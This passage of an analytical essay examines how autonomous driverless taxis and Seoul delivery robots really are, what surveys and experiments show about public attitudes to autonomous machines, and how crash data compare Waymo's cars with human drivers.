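These sums don't show how often the cars request help. All seven companies refused to disclose that, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent help would undermine their claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure of its driving system. This objection is reasonable, because its cars may request help they don't need, and a request that the car resolves alone is little evidence that it depends on people. But Markey also asked what proportion of remote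 sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, a figure that would largely avoid this objection, and Waymo treated that as a trade secret too.

Zoox's letter provides some indirect evidence that a fleet can depend on its remote staff, even if each car can stop safely without their help. Zoox wrote that when its assistants are too busy, it may bring in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

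### What does "unsupervised" mean in Austin?

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the fleet appeared to be operating without supervision in August 2026.

"Unsupervised" here most plausibly means that no employee has to watch the road on each trip, not that nobody can step in. Five months earlier, Tesla had told Markey that remote operators in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, supported the service. They watched a queue of help requests and connected to a car only when software assigned them to it. Unless Tesla has since abolished this arrangement, an operator can still take control of a car after it requests help.

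Tesla told the senator where its operators work but not how many there are, so outsiders cannot work out how many cars each operator looks after, or whether that ratio improved when the cars became "unsupervised".

### Cleaners, tow trucks and firefighters

Remote assistants are only a small part of the workforce behind a driverless taxi. In its letter, Waymo says it also creates jobs for mechanics, electricians, cleaners and other service staff, security guards, and professional drivers who help to test the technology.

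Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed an anonymous contractor at Waymo's depots in San Francisco, whose main job was managing zones of a parking lot. The publication is openly hostile to Waymo, and one worker's account cannot show what conditions are like across the company, but no one disputes that such work exists. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, compares the people who update, clean and retrieve robotaxis with those who collect and repair shared electric scooters.

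Some of the work falls on people the company doesn't employ. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who dozed off and woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. A human taxi driver would have woken him. Driving is only part of a taxi driver's job, and when a company automates it, the other tasks are left to someone else or go undone.

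Driverless cars also need more help on bad days than averages suggest. On 4 July 2026, fireworks disrupted driverless cars in San Francisco, and traffic jams drained many of their batteries, which made the jams worse. Guillaud reports that the city's mayor then urged members of Congress to regulate robotaxis. A remote assistant can suggest a path around a van but cannot recharge a flat battery. Dozens of cars that stop on the same evening can block the streets and overwhelm the people who have to move them, even if each car stops safely and would be only a minor nuisance on its own.

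### The Seoul robots that travel 99.2 per cent of the way alone

Figures for delivery robots seem more precise. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery platform Baemin, announced in December 2026 that its robots in Seoul's Gangnam District cover 99.2 per cent of their distance without human help. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that the service began in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20. They carry goods from one shop to customers up to about 2.5 kilometres away.

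The 99.2 per cent figure comes from the company's own operations, not from a study with a published method. The robots now drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves and have covered over 40,000 kilometres in total, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026). If the 99.2 per cent applies to a current month, people were involved in about 56 kilometres of driving, or a little under 3 kilometres for each robot.

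Woowa Brothers reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level, but Lee gives neither the initial number nor the current one. The robots might still need help on a typical trip, if the rate fell from eight interventions per delivery to one, or they might usually manage alone, if it fell from one intervention every two deliveries to one every 16.

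The reasons staff intervene are just as unclear. Rojas (2026) claims in the headline of *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that staff steer the robots through "every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel", but offers no data from Seoul to support this. The claim also fits badly with the company's figure of 99.2 per cent. On a 2-kilometre delivery, the remaining 0.8 per cent is only 16 metres, and steering a robot across one wide avenue could take up all of it. Staff might still be *approving* many crossings while the robots stand still, which would not add to the distance they steer.

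In an interview with 전 (2026), *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, Kim Byung-oh, who heads the company's robotics laboratory, described a new rear camera to cover a blind spot and efforts to make the robots drive reliably in bad weather. He also acknowledged that some customers hesitate to use the service because they have to come down to the ground floor. A human courier would normally climb the stairs or take the lift, so the customer now does the last part of the delivery, which a measure of the robot's driving doesn't count.

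Passers-by also help robots. Rojas mentions research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a delivery robot that had got stuck. A company that counts only interventions by its own operators might record such a trip as one the robot completed alone.

### One trip, several scores

The 99.2 per cent in Lee's headline is a share of journeys, but in the article it is a share of distance. An imaginary delivery shows how much this difference matters. A robot carries groceries 2 kilometres in half an hour. It stops at three crossings, where an operator looks through its cameras for ten seconds before telling it to go. Near the end, scaffolding blocks the pavement, and the operator takes 30 seconds to steer the robot 16 metres around it. The operator, who looks after 20 robots, has given this one a minute of attention in total.

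| Measure | Score | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distance without human intervention | 99.2% | The robot hardly needs anyone |
| Interventions per trip | 4, or one every 500 metres | The robot often needs help |
| Operators per robot | 0.05 | The robot needs little labour |
| Share of trips with no intervention | 0% | The robot never manages alone |

All four scores are correct. If every delivery went like this one, the company could advertise 99.2 per cent autonomy even though no robot ever reached a customer without help. The percentage would be the same if, out of every 125 equally long trips, 124 needed no help and an operator steered the robot throughout the other. Almost every trip would then be independent, as Lee's headline suggests.

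Share of distance is probably the least informative of these measures. It leaves out help a robot receives while standing still, and it improves when the route gets easier. If the shop moved 2 kilometres further away along an empty path, the robot's score would rise to 99.6 per cent, although it would need the same four interventions.

The number of robots per operator is the most useful figure for an employer, but it depends partly on how the company organises the work. When the Seoul service began, one operator watched two or three robots continuously. According to 변, the number had risen to more than ten by April 2026 and is now above 20. Lee reports that operators now receive a task when a robot needs help, instead of watching every robot. The robots have presumably improved as well, but a company could raise this ratio considerably just by no longer having staff watch robots that don't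 need help.

The number of interventions per trip comes closest to measuring independence, provided that the company separates approving a crossing from steering and counts help from bystanders. Judging a change in that number also requires knowing the original rate. For example, Serve Robotics, an American operator with more than 2,000 robots, cut interventions by a third with new software, according to Rojas, but without the original rate that could be a large improvement or a small one.

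### Which kinds of autonomy do these machines have?

Driverless taxis are largely independent of human direction in normal service. The Seoul robots probably are too, though it is unclear how much of the operators' help is steering. A company may also let a vehicle do less than it can, as NASA did with the early Mars rovers. For example, May Mobility's vehicles can propose a manoeuvre outside their approved behaviour but may need an employee's permission to carry it out.

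Waymo's cars are only partly able to operate reliably without supervision. Nobody has to watch each car, but the fleet still needs someone on call to help. Waymo could probably have each assistant cover more cars as its software improves, but some passengers would be stranded if there were no assistants at all. If the cars rely on this help for important functions, they are cooperative rather than autonomous in SAE International's terminology.

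The passenger chooses the destination whether or not the car needs advice on the way, so this help has no bearing on self-government.

### Don't human drivers need help too?

Human drivers obey traffic lights, call tow trucks and take advice from dispatchers, and nobody concludes that they can't drive by themselves. Aurora likens its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise lorry drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because they monitor a flight for its whole duration, whereas its assistants deal with one request and move on. If pilots still count as flying the plane even with that continuous support, occasional advice isn't enough to show that a car isn't driving itself.

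The objection works against the view that all outside help cancels autonomy. Human drivers and driverless cars both use traffic lights and tow trucks, so using them doesn't make one less independent than the other. Dispatchers are a less convincing parallel to remote assistants. A dispatcher may tell a lorry driver that a road is closed, but the driver normally works out how to get past the cones. A remote assistant may have to interpret the cones for the car, which is much closer to driving.

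Human drivers occasionally need that kind of help too, such as when a stranger guides a lorry as it reverses into a narrow yard. The important questions are how often a driver needs help and what happens when it isn't available. A lorry driver whose dispatcher doesn't answer can usually get out, look around and carry on. A driverless lorry that pulls over in the same situation keeps everyone safe but doesn't deliver its load. Companies could measure this dependence by switching off the remote link on a closed course and counting how many trips the vehicles complete and how many they end safely.

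## What do surveys and experiments show about how people value autonomous machines?

Most people in Britain and the United States tell pollsters they would not feel comfortable in a driverless car. They mostly cite safety, jobs and having nobody there to help. Hardly any surveys measure what people think of a machine's independence in itself, though a few experiments vary how independent the machine is.

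### How many people want to ride in a driverless car?

On 29 January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether Britain should allow fully driverless cars, meaning "vehicles with no human driver on board", on its roads. Twenty per cent thought it should, and 62 per cent thought it should not. About a quarter said they would be willing to ride in one if the cars were legal, while 43 per cent said they would be very unwilling.

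Americans are similarly reluctant. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February and found that 71 per cent would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 adult US citizens a longer list of questions between 1 and 5 May. *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), which YouGov conducted for the Greater London Authority (GLA), the capital's regional government, asked 1,053 Londoners about driverless taxis between 12 and 19 June.

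| Survey in 2026 | Question, in brief | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain | Should Britain allow driverless cars? | 20% | 62% |
| YouGov, Britain | Would you be willing to ride in one? | 23% | 68% |
| Pew Research Center, US | Would you be at least somewhat comfortable riding in one? | 23% | 71% |
| YouGov, US | Would you want to ride in one? | 36%, including 4% who already had | 55% |
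| YouGov, US | Do you support allowing driverless taxis in your town? | 31% | 51% |
| GLA, London | Do you support driverless taxis in London? | 29% | 42% |
| GLA, London | Would you be likely to use one? | 29% | 61% |

People answer these similar questions differently. In London, 61 per cent are unlikely to use a driverless taxi but only 42 per cent oppose having them, so at least 19 per cent don't oppose a service they don't expect to use. Londoners could say that they neither supported nor opposed the taxis, and 23 per cent did. The British question about legality had no such middle answer, which may partly explain why opposition looks 20 points higher in Britain as a whole.

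People can also want to ride in a driverless car without feeling comfortable in one, just as they ride roller coasters that make them nervous. In YouGov's American survey, 36 per cent had ridden in a driverless car or wanted to, while only 23 per cent of Pew's respondents would be at least somewhat comfortable in one. The two surveys had different samples, so the exact gap means little. The Harris Poll UK's *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* treats the difference between what people say they would do and how comfortable they feel as a separate measure.

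None of these answers shows how much people value autonomy. Someone may be delighted that a rover can pick its own way across Mars but too nervous to sit in a driverless taxi. Someone else may ride in one every day because it is cheap, without caring whether software or a remote employee is steering.

### Does a ride change people's minds?

Only 5 per cent of Pew's respondents had ridden in a driverless car. Of those who had, 40 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not.

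Riding in a driverless car may make people more comfortable with it, but people who already like the idea are also more likely to book a ride. In a group of 1,000 Americans with Pew's percentages, 50 have ridden in a driverless car, and 20 of them are very comfortable with it. About 48 of the other 950 are also very comfortable with it. Suppose that all 68 had always felt that way, and that 20 of them booked a ride, along with 30 less confident people. Pew's results would look the same, even though no ride had changed anybody's mind. To find out whether rides change minds, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after their first trip.

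Living near driverless taxis doesn't seem to be enough to make people trust them. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, between 20 February and 10 May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5 per cent had used a driverless taxi in the past year, while 28 per cent had used a service with drivers, such as Uber or Lyft. Only 9 per cent considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey. The researchers couldn't tell whether residents distrusted Waymo's technology or the way other drivers would behave around it.

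### Do the people with most to gain want it most?

Driverless cars could do a lot for people who cannot drive because of old age or disability, but older people are among the least keen on them. In YouGov's American survey, 47 per cent of adults under 30 were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, compared with only 16 per cent of those aged 65 or over. TransportXtra's *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars* reports a similar pattern in a 2025 survey by the research company Consumer Intelligence. Almost half of British drivers over 65 said they would "definitely not" ride in a self-driving car, compared with 16 per cent of those aged 25 to 34.

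The British survey covered only drivers, so it left out older people who have given up driving. An 80-year-old man who still has his car would compare a driverless taxi with driving himself, while a neighbour who has given up her licence would compare it with taking the bus or asking her daughter for a lift. She may be more interested than he is, but a survey that covers only drivers, or reports results only by age group, would not show this.

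Disabled Londoners were more likely than others to worry about whether driverless cars could respond to unexpected situations. This worry is reasonable, because the people who would gain the most from a driverless car can also be the worst affected when it fails. If a taxi stops in the wrong place, a passenger who can walk can get out and find her own way, but a wheelchair user may have to wait inside until help comes.

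In a survey by The Harris Poll UK, half of the British consumers surveyed expected lower fares from driverless taxis, but only 22 per cent recognised greater mobility for people who cannot drive as a benefit. People who don't need this benefit may not think of it.

### Are some countries keener than others?

In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that their greatest fear is job losses. But when the GLA asked Londoners to choose up to three main concerns, only 25 per cent chose job losses, which came sixth. Londoners may differ from other Britons, but the rankings probably also depend on how pollsters ask. People who can pick only three worries about a taxi may think first of their own safety.

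The widest comparison comes from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes around the world ask the same questions. It asked people "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" on a scale from 0 to 10. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) counts answers from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable. By that measure, an average of 57 per cent of adults were uncomfortable across 29 countries, which did not include Britain. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, and people in the Philippines were the most concerned. Americans were more uncomfortable than average, although their country has had driverless taxis for years.

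Bautista and colleagues calculate that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes, and the rest is among people in the same country. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what any one person thinks, and many Japanese people will be more nervous than many Americans.

But countries can still differ widely when the share is this small. If 57 per cent of people are uncomfortable in a typical country, a share of 5 per cent would put roughly a third of countries below 47 per cent or above 67 per cent, by the usual formula for this kind of statistical model. A gap of 20 points would matter to a taxi company choosing where to start.

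The institutes also collected their data at different times between late 2022 and early 2026. Opinions could have changed a lot in that period, so two countries may look different partly because one was surveyed years before the other.

About half of the respondents to the same survey were uncomfortable with robotic surgery. Americans were close to the international average on surgery, although they were more uncomfortable than average with driverless cars. People evidently don't have a single attitude to all autonomous machines.

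### Do people object to the machine or miss the driver?

In the American YouGov survey, people could select any number of advantages and disadvantages of a driverless taxi compared with one that has a human driver. Here are their answers, grouped by topic.

| Subject | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| How well the car drives | Less human error (25%), fewer accidents (17%) | Technical malfunctions (59%), difficulty with unexpected situations (53%), overly cautious driving (13%) |
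| Having no driver in the car | No tipping (45%), no social interaction (34%), less risk of harm from a driver (29%), more privacy (26%), less discrimination (25%) | Lack of human assistance (49%), no social interaction (27%), less privacy (15%) |
| Convenience and cost | Available at all hours (40%), lower cost (20%), shorter trips (7%) | Longer trips (10%) |
| The passenger's control | None offered | Limited ability to adjust the route (36%) |
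| Effects beyond the trip | None offered | Job losses (59%), confusion about liability (40%) |

Several of the most popular advantages come from having no driver in the car rather than from the car driving itself. If a distant employee steered the car by remote control, as in the "Phantom Auto" demonstrations of the 1920s, the passenger still wouldn't have to make conversation and probably wouldn't have to tip. She would lose some privacy, but few of the other benefits in that row depend on who or what is driving.

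Some passengers feel safer from harassment or crime without a driver. In Los Angeles County, 21 per cent of women rated driverless services safe or very safe in this respect, against 13 per cent for services with drivers. The advantage is modest, since most women did not rate either kind of service as safe, but it contrasts with the very low rating that respondents in the county gave driverless services for safety from crashes.

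A driver can also help passengers, and almost half of Americans counted the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage. The GLA's survey of Londoners listed "absence of a human driver" and the car's ability to handle unexpected situations as separate options. 28 per cent chose the absence of a driver as a main concern, and 48 per cent chose the car's ability to handle unexpected situations. So some people seem to mind the absence of a driver in itself, but more worry about what the car will do when something goes wrong.

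YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. Most are uncomfortable with self-driving cars, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* Passengers don't direct a self-driving train any more than they direct a driverless taxi, so Londoners can't be objecting to every machine that drives itself. The train also drives itself whether or not staff are on board, so their presence must make passengers more comfortable for some reason other than reducing automation in normal running.

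However, the staff member could be reassuring for different reasons. He might help a passenger who faints, deal with a drunk one, or take over the controls if the system fails. The first two are about human company and help, while the third is about reliability, because he would be part of the fallback. A pollster could separate these reasons by describing a staff member who has first-aid training but no access to the controls.

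Trains also run on tracks, where nobody overtakes or opens a car door, and Londoners have used driverless trains on the Docklands Light Railway since 1987. Either fact could explain why they are more relaxed about trains.

### Would people mind if the cars were safe?

Many people who currently distrust driverless cars expect them to improve. When YouGov asked Americans which was "currently safer to ride in", 65 per cent chose a car with an average person driving and 7 per cent chose a driverless car. When it asked about 50 years from now, 34 per cent chose the human driver, 30 per cent chose the driverless car and 26 per cent were unsure. Londoners also tend to believe that self-driving cars will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers.

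This suggests that for many people the problem is temporary. It doesn't show that they would get in once it was solved, because a person can accept that a machine is safe and still dislike depending on it. Some people are afraid of flying even though they know the accident statistics very well.

One poll came close to testing this. On 14 October 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,000 British adults to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver at the same price and convenience, and 85 per cent chose the human driver while 6 per cent chose the driverless taxi. This is weaker evidence that people want a person at the wheel than the margin suggests, because the question did not ask them to assume that the two taxis were equally safe, and 79 per cent of respondents trusted driverless taxis "not very much" or "not at all". Anyone who thinks the driverless taxi is more likely to crash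 will choose the human driver, whatever they think of machine autonomy.

The same poll hints that people care about driving conditions as well as the technology in general. Twelve per cent would be comfortable in a driverless taxi in any weather, and 22 per cent only in good weather. The second group was in effect setting its own operational design domain.

### What happens when experimenters vary a machine's independence?

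Opinion polls compare a driverless car with an ordinary one, but the two differ in independence, reliability and who else is in the car. Experimenters can vary one of these factors at a time.

*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) studied whether a robot's apparent autonomy affects how people accept it. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a review of security research, describes the design. The experimenters recruited 176 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them videos either of robots that could disregard human commands or of robots that could only obey. Participants then rated how much the robots threatened jobs, resources, safety and human identity, and said whether they supported robotics research.

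They saw the autonomous robots as a greater "realistic threat". In social psychology, this term means a threat to tangible things such as jobs, resources and safety, rather than to a group's sense of what makes it special. It does not mean that the threat is likely. The paper's title says that autonomous robots also threaten human identity and uniqueness.

If the experimenters split their participants into two equal groups, a difference would have to be about 0.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant by the usual test. Psychologists conventionally consider that a fairly small effect, so the experiment could detect moderate differences but would easily miss slight ones. The participants also only watched videos, and people might react differently to a robot that had been cleaning their kitchen for a year.

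The bigger problem in interpreting the result is that being able to disregard commands is only one kind of independence. A driverless taxi that always takes its passengers where they ask would be grouped with the obedient robots, even though nobody steers it. The participants were therefore responding to the possibility of disobedience, and they may have had different kinds in mind, such as a robot refusing a harmful order or following its own plans. An experiment that showed both kinds of disobedience would make it much clearer whether people fear machines that govern themselves or just any machine they cannot command.

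Other experiments suggest that people want some control but not necessarily much. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts of students' test scores and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and the size of the changes they were allowed to make had little effect on that choice.

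This might apply to the 36 per cent of Americans who dislike having a limited ability to adjust a driverless taxi's route. A company could let passengers choose a slower, smoother ride or avoid a street they find frightening, and leave the rest of the driving to the car. But some adjustments to a car's driving would put cyclists at risk, whereas a person who adjusts a forecast risks only her own bonus.

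People may also turn down an autonomous product because they like doing the work themselves. De Bellis, Johar and Poletti (2023) argue in *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products* that some people find meaning in manual tasks and are less willing to buy machines that take those tasks over. A keen gardener may be sure that a robot lawnmower would cut the grass as well as she does and still not want one, because she would lose work she enjoys. Making the robot more reliable wouldn't persuade her. A keen driver who owns a sports car may reject a self-driving car for the same reason.

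### What did people in a simulated driverless car want?

For *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang put 14 people, one at a time, in a real car surrounded by screens at a Nissan research centre in Silicon Valley. The simulated car drove them to imaginary meetings while they worked on their phones or laptops. On each of two drives it stopped, once at roadworks and once at an accident. To get past, it had to cross a line that drivers may not normally cross. A remote supervisor could send it a path, but the passengers could take over at any time. The researchers filmed the passengers and interviewed them afterwards.

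Many of the participants worked for the company, some of them on automated vehicles, and everyone knew the simulator couldn't hurt them. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how common any opinion is. It is more useful for learning what people have in mind when they like or dislike an autonomous car, which a tick-box survey can't show.

Stayton and colleagues identified three themes. One was freedom from the task of driving, which most participants enjoyed. Another was independence, the feeling of going where one wants without relying on anyone. The third was closer to dependence, because a self-driving car made passengers rely on a network of software and strangers. They conclude that an "autonomous car" is both a car that is autonomous and "the car that makes me more autonomous".

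Participants' views of self-driving depended on the trip and on who else was in the car. One participant, an administrative assistant, looked forward to making phone calls in a self-driving car but was appalled by the idea of a self-driving motorcycle. "I want to drive when it's fun to drive and I'm in the mood," she said. Several would trust the car with their own safety sooner than with that of friends or family, and one would turn the automation off if his partner were with him. For these participants, being responsible for someone meant doing the driving, not just choosing the option with the lowest risk. A survey question about whether they would ride in a driverless car can't capture this difference unless it specifies who else is in the car.

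Participants disagreed about the remote supervisor. One man worried that "somebody else is in charge of my car" and wasn't sure he was allowed to interfere, but he also found it relaxing to leave the problem to her. Another thought the supervisor would know more than he did because she could see through the sensors of several cars. A designer felt that a person who knew his location would be "stalking" him, but he minded less if a computer had the same information.

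Many participants trusted the software more than an unknown human. Most of them felt better on learning that the supervisor only plotted a path (remote assistance) and did not steer the car (remote driving). They preferred the car to be more independent because they had no idea how good the supervisor was.

Passengers on self-driving trains are more comfortable when they can see a member of staff, but a supervisor whom passengers can't see may make them less comfortable. One participant wanted to know the name of his "guardian angel", even if the system made it up. Another wanted a star rating for each supervisor, though she also thought it wrong for a company to hide how much people were involved. Both suggestions would be cheap to try in a real service.

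### Which kind of autonomy do people seem to want?

People most clearly want machines that work reliably without supervision. Malfunctions and unexpected situations are among the biggest worries in both London and the United States, and people can want a taxi that handles a flooded road without valuing autonomy for its own sake. For many, though, reliability includes having someone available to help, so they may not want a machine that operates entirely without people.

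People are more selective about independence from human direction, and judge it by how it affects their own independence. They like it when it frees their attention or spares them a driver's company, and dislike it when it stops them from changing the route, looking after a passenger or enjoying the drive. Participants in the focus groups for *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) took a similar view of social robots. They thought designers who value autonomy should focus on helping users make their own decisions, not on what the robot can do.

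None of these polls covers self-government. The robots in Złotowski and colleagues' study come closest because they could disregard commands, and people found them threatening. But a robot can disregard commands without having chosen any goals of its own.

A better survey would offer a choice between two taxis with the same price, route and crash record, one driven by software and the other by a remote employee. Anyone who preferred the first would have some reason to value the car's independence other than safety, cost or having no driver in the car. None of the polls described here includes this comparison.

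Researchers already use a similar method for household robots. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) presented people with four versions of the same robot. One was fully autonomous, one followed a program its user had written, one had a remote operator, and one was controlled directly by its user. Participants were asked how much in control each would make them feel, and which they would prefer for various tasks, including some that could affect their family's health. The programmed robot acts alone but does what its user has decided, so comparing it with the fully autonomous one can show whether people mind a robot acting without them or mind somebody else deciding what it does.

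The same method could test attitudes to self-government. Pollsters could ask people about a car that refuses to drive because its brakes are faulty and one that refuses because it judges the trip pointless. If people welcomed the first refusal and rejected the second, they would be objecting to a machine with its own purposes rather than to disobedience in general.

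## Does more independence make a machine safer?

A machine that works without human direction avoids the mistakes a person would have made in directing it, but it may have nobody to correct its own mistakes. Which matters more depends on how good the machine is at the task. Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often than human drivers on city streets, yet in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways.

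### Too much freedom or too little

Bradshaw and colleagues chart machines on two axes, self-sufficiency (reliable unsupervised operation) and self-directedness (independence from human direction). A machine with little of either is a *burden*, because people have to direct it constantly. *Over-trust* means giving a machine more freedom than its competence justifies, and *under-reliance* means giving it less. A machine with plenty of both can still cause trouble if people can't tell what it is doing or what it will do next. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, may not know whether it has stopped for a cyclist she can't see or because of a fault.

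The rover is Bradshaw and colleagues' own example of under-reliance. The other positions in this table are rough estimates.

| Machine and situation | Self-directedness | Self-sufficiency | Position on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance system, driver watching the road | Low | Low | Burden |
| The same system, driver reading email | High | Low | Over-trust |
| Early Mars rover | Low | Fairly high | Under-reliance |
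| Driverless taxi on city streets | High | High | Possibly not well understood |
| The same taxi in a closed freeway lane | High | Low | Over-trust |

The table shows two ways over-trust can arise. The driver who starts reading email gives her car more freedom without making it more competent. The taxi keeps the same freedom when it goes from the city to the freeway, where it is less competent.

Bradshaw and colleagues advise designers to increase both qualities together. This is sensible, but the two kinds of mismatch are not equally harmful. NASA's caution took extra time and staff, while trusting its rover too much could have meant losing a machine that nobody could repair. Too little freedom is often the safer mistake when a machine can wait for instructions. It's less clearly safer for a car, because a car that stops in a fast lane to wait for advice is a hazard.

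### Why a better machine can need a better supervisor

Letting a machine do the work while a person watches it is a compromise that often works badly, for reasons Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where an operator watches an automatic process and takes over when something goes wrong.

Designers automate an industrial plant partly because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators who only watch gradually lose the skill of running the process by hand. When they have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control, whereas the driver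 of a Level 3 car may get only seconds.

Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if little happens. An alarm can help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether those decisions are right.

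A better machine can make the machine and its driver less safe together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driving system makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and its driver catches 99 per cent of them, so one gets past her. An improved system makes only 10 mistakes over the same distance, but the driver has come to trust it and catches only 80 per cent, so two get past her.

| System | Mistakes per million miles | Share the driver catches | Uncaught mistakes per million miles |
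|---|---|---|---|
| Original, supervised | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Improved, supervised | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Improved, unsupervised | 10 | None | 10 |
| Excellent, unsupervised | 1 | None | 1 |

The improved system would be safer than the original if its driver caught more than 90 per cent of its mistakes. The 99 per cent in the first row is generous, since a driver travelling at 30 miles an hour would wait an average of 333 hours between mistakes.

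As the third row shows, removing even a driver who catches only 80 per cent of mistakes raises the number of uncaught mistakes from two to ten. Removing her would make the car safer only if she caused more than eight dangerous mistakes per million miles herself, for example by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment. To match the original combination without her, a manufacturer needs a system 100 times as reliable as the original.

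Bainbridge recommended that operators practice on simulators and that machines fail in obvious ways, so that nobody mistakes a failure for normal operation. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. A Level 4 taxi that pulls over by itself follows this advice, which is much easier to apply to a car than to an aircraft in flight.

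### Do driverless taxis crash less often than people?

The best recent comparison by researchers outside Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The data on human drivers' crashes came from police records. Waymo supplied its own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report them.

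Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, while people often don't report their crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars. This left Waymo's cars with 64 crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

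In the table below, a ratio of 1 means Waymo's cars had such crashes as often as human drivers did. The confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes worth reporting to police | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
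| Crashes involving only one vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Side-on and angled collisions | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Running into the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. The result for cyclists is inconclusive because it is based on three crashes and is consistent with either a large improvement or a large decline in safety.

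Waymo publishes figures for a much longer distance, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which works out to about 3 instead of an expected 58. The company counts 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65 for human drivers. Waymo is reporting on its own product, but outsiders can check the figures because anyone can download the mileage and the list of crashes.

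Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers its taxis are compared with. In San Francisco, an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found that the taxis had only 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds, and it used a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71, which includes an allowance for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. The IIHS study includes people driving around Oakland and other nearby areas, which probably makes its human rate too low for a fair comparison with taxis that worked mainly in the dense city. Waymo has a lower crash rate in both comparisons, but the size of the difference is less certain than a narrow confidence interval suggests.

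### What the crash figures leave out

No driverless car in the IIHS data was involved in a fatal crash, but this is weak evidence that the cars are less deadly than human drivers. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so Waymo's cars would have about a one in three chance of driving that far without one even if they were just as deadly. They would need to drive roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at the usual level of confidence, that they were less deadly. Waymo's larger figures don't show this either, because they combine deaths with serious injuries.

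Both comparisons exclude freeways, and neither covers driving in snow. The human drivers include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so a sober, attentive driver may gain less safety than average by taking a taxi.

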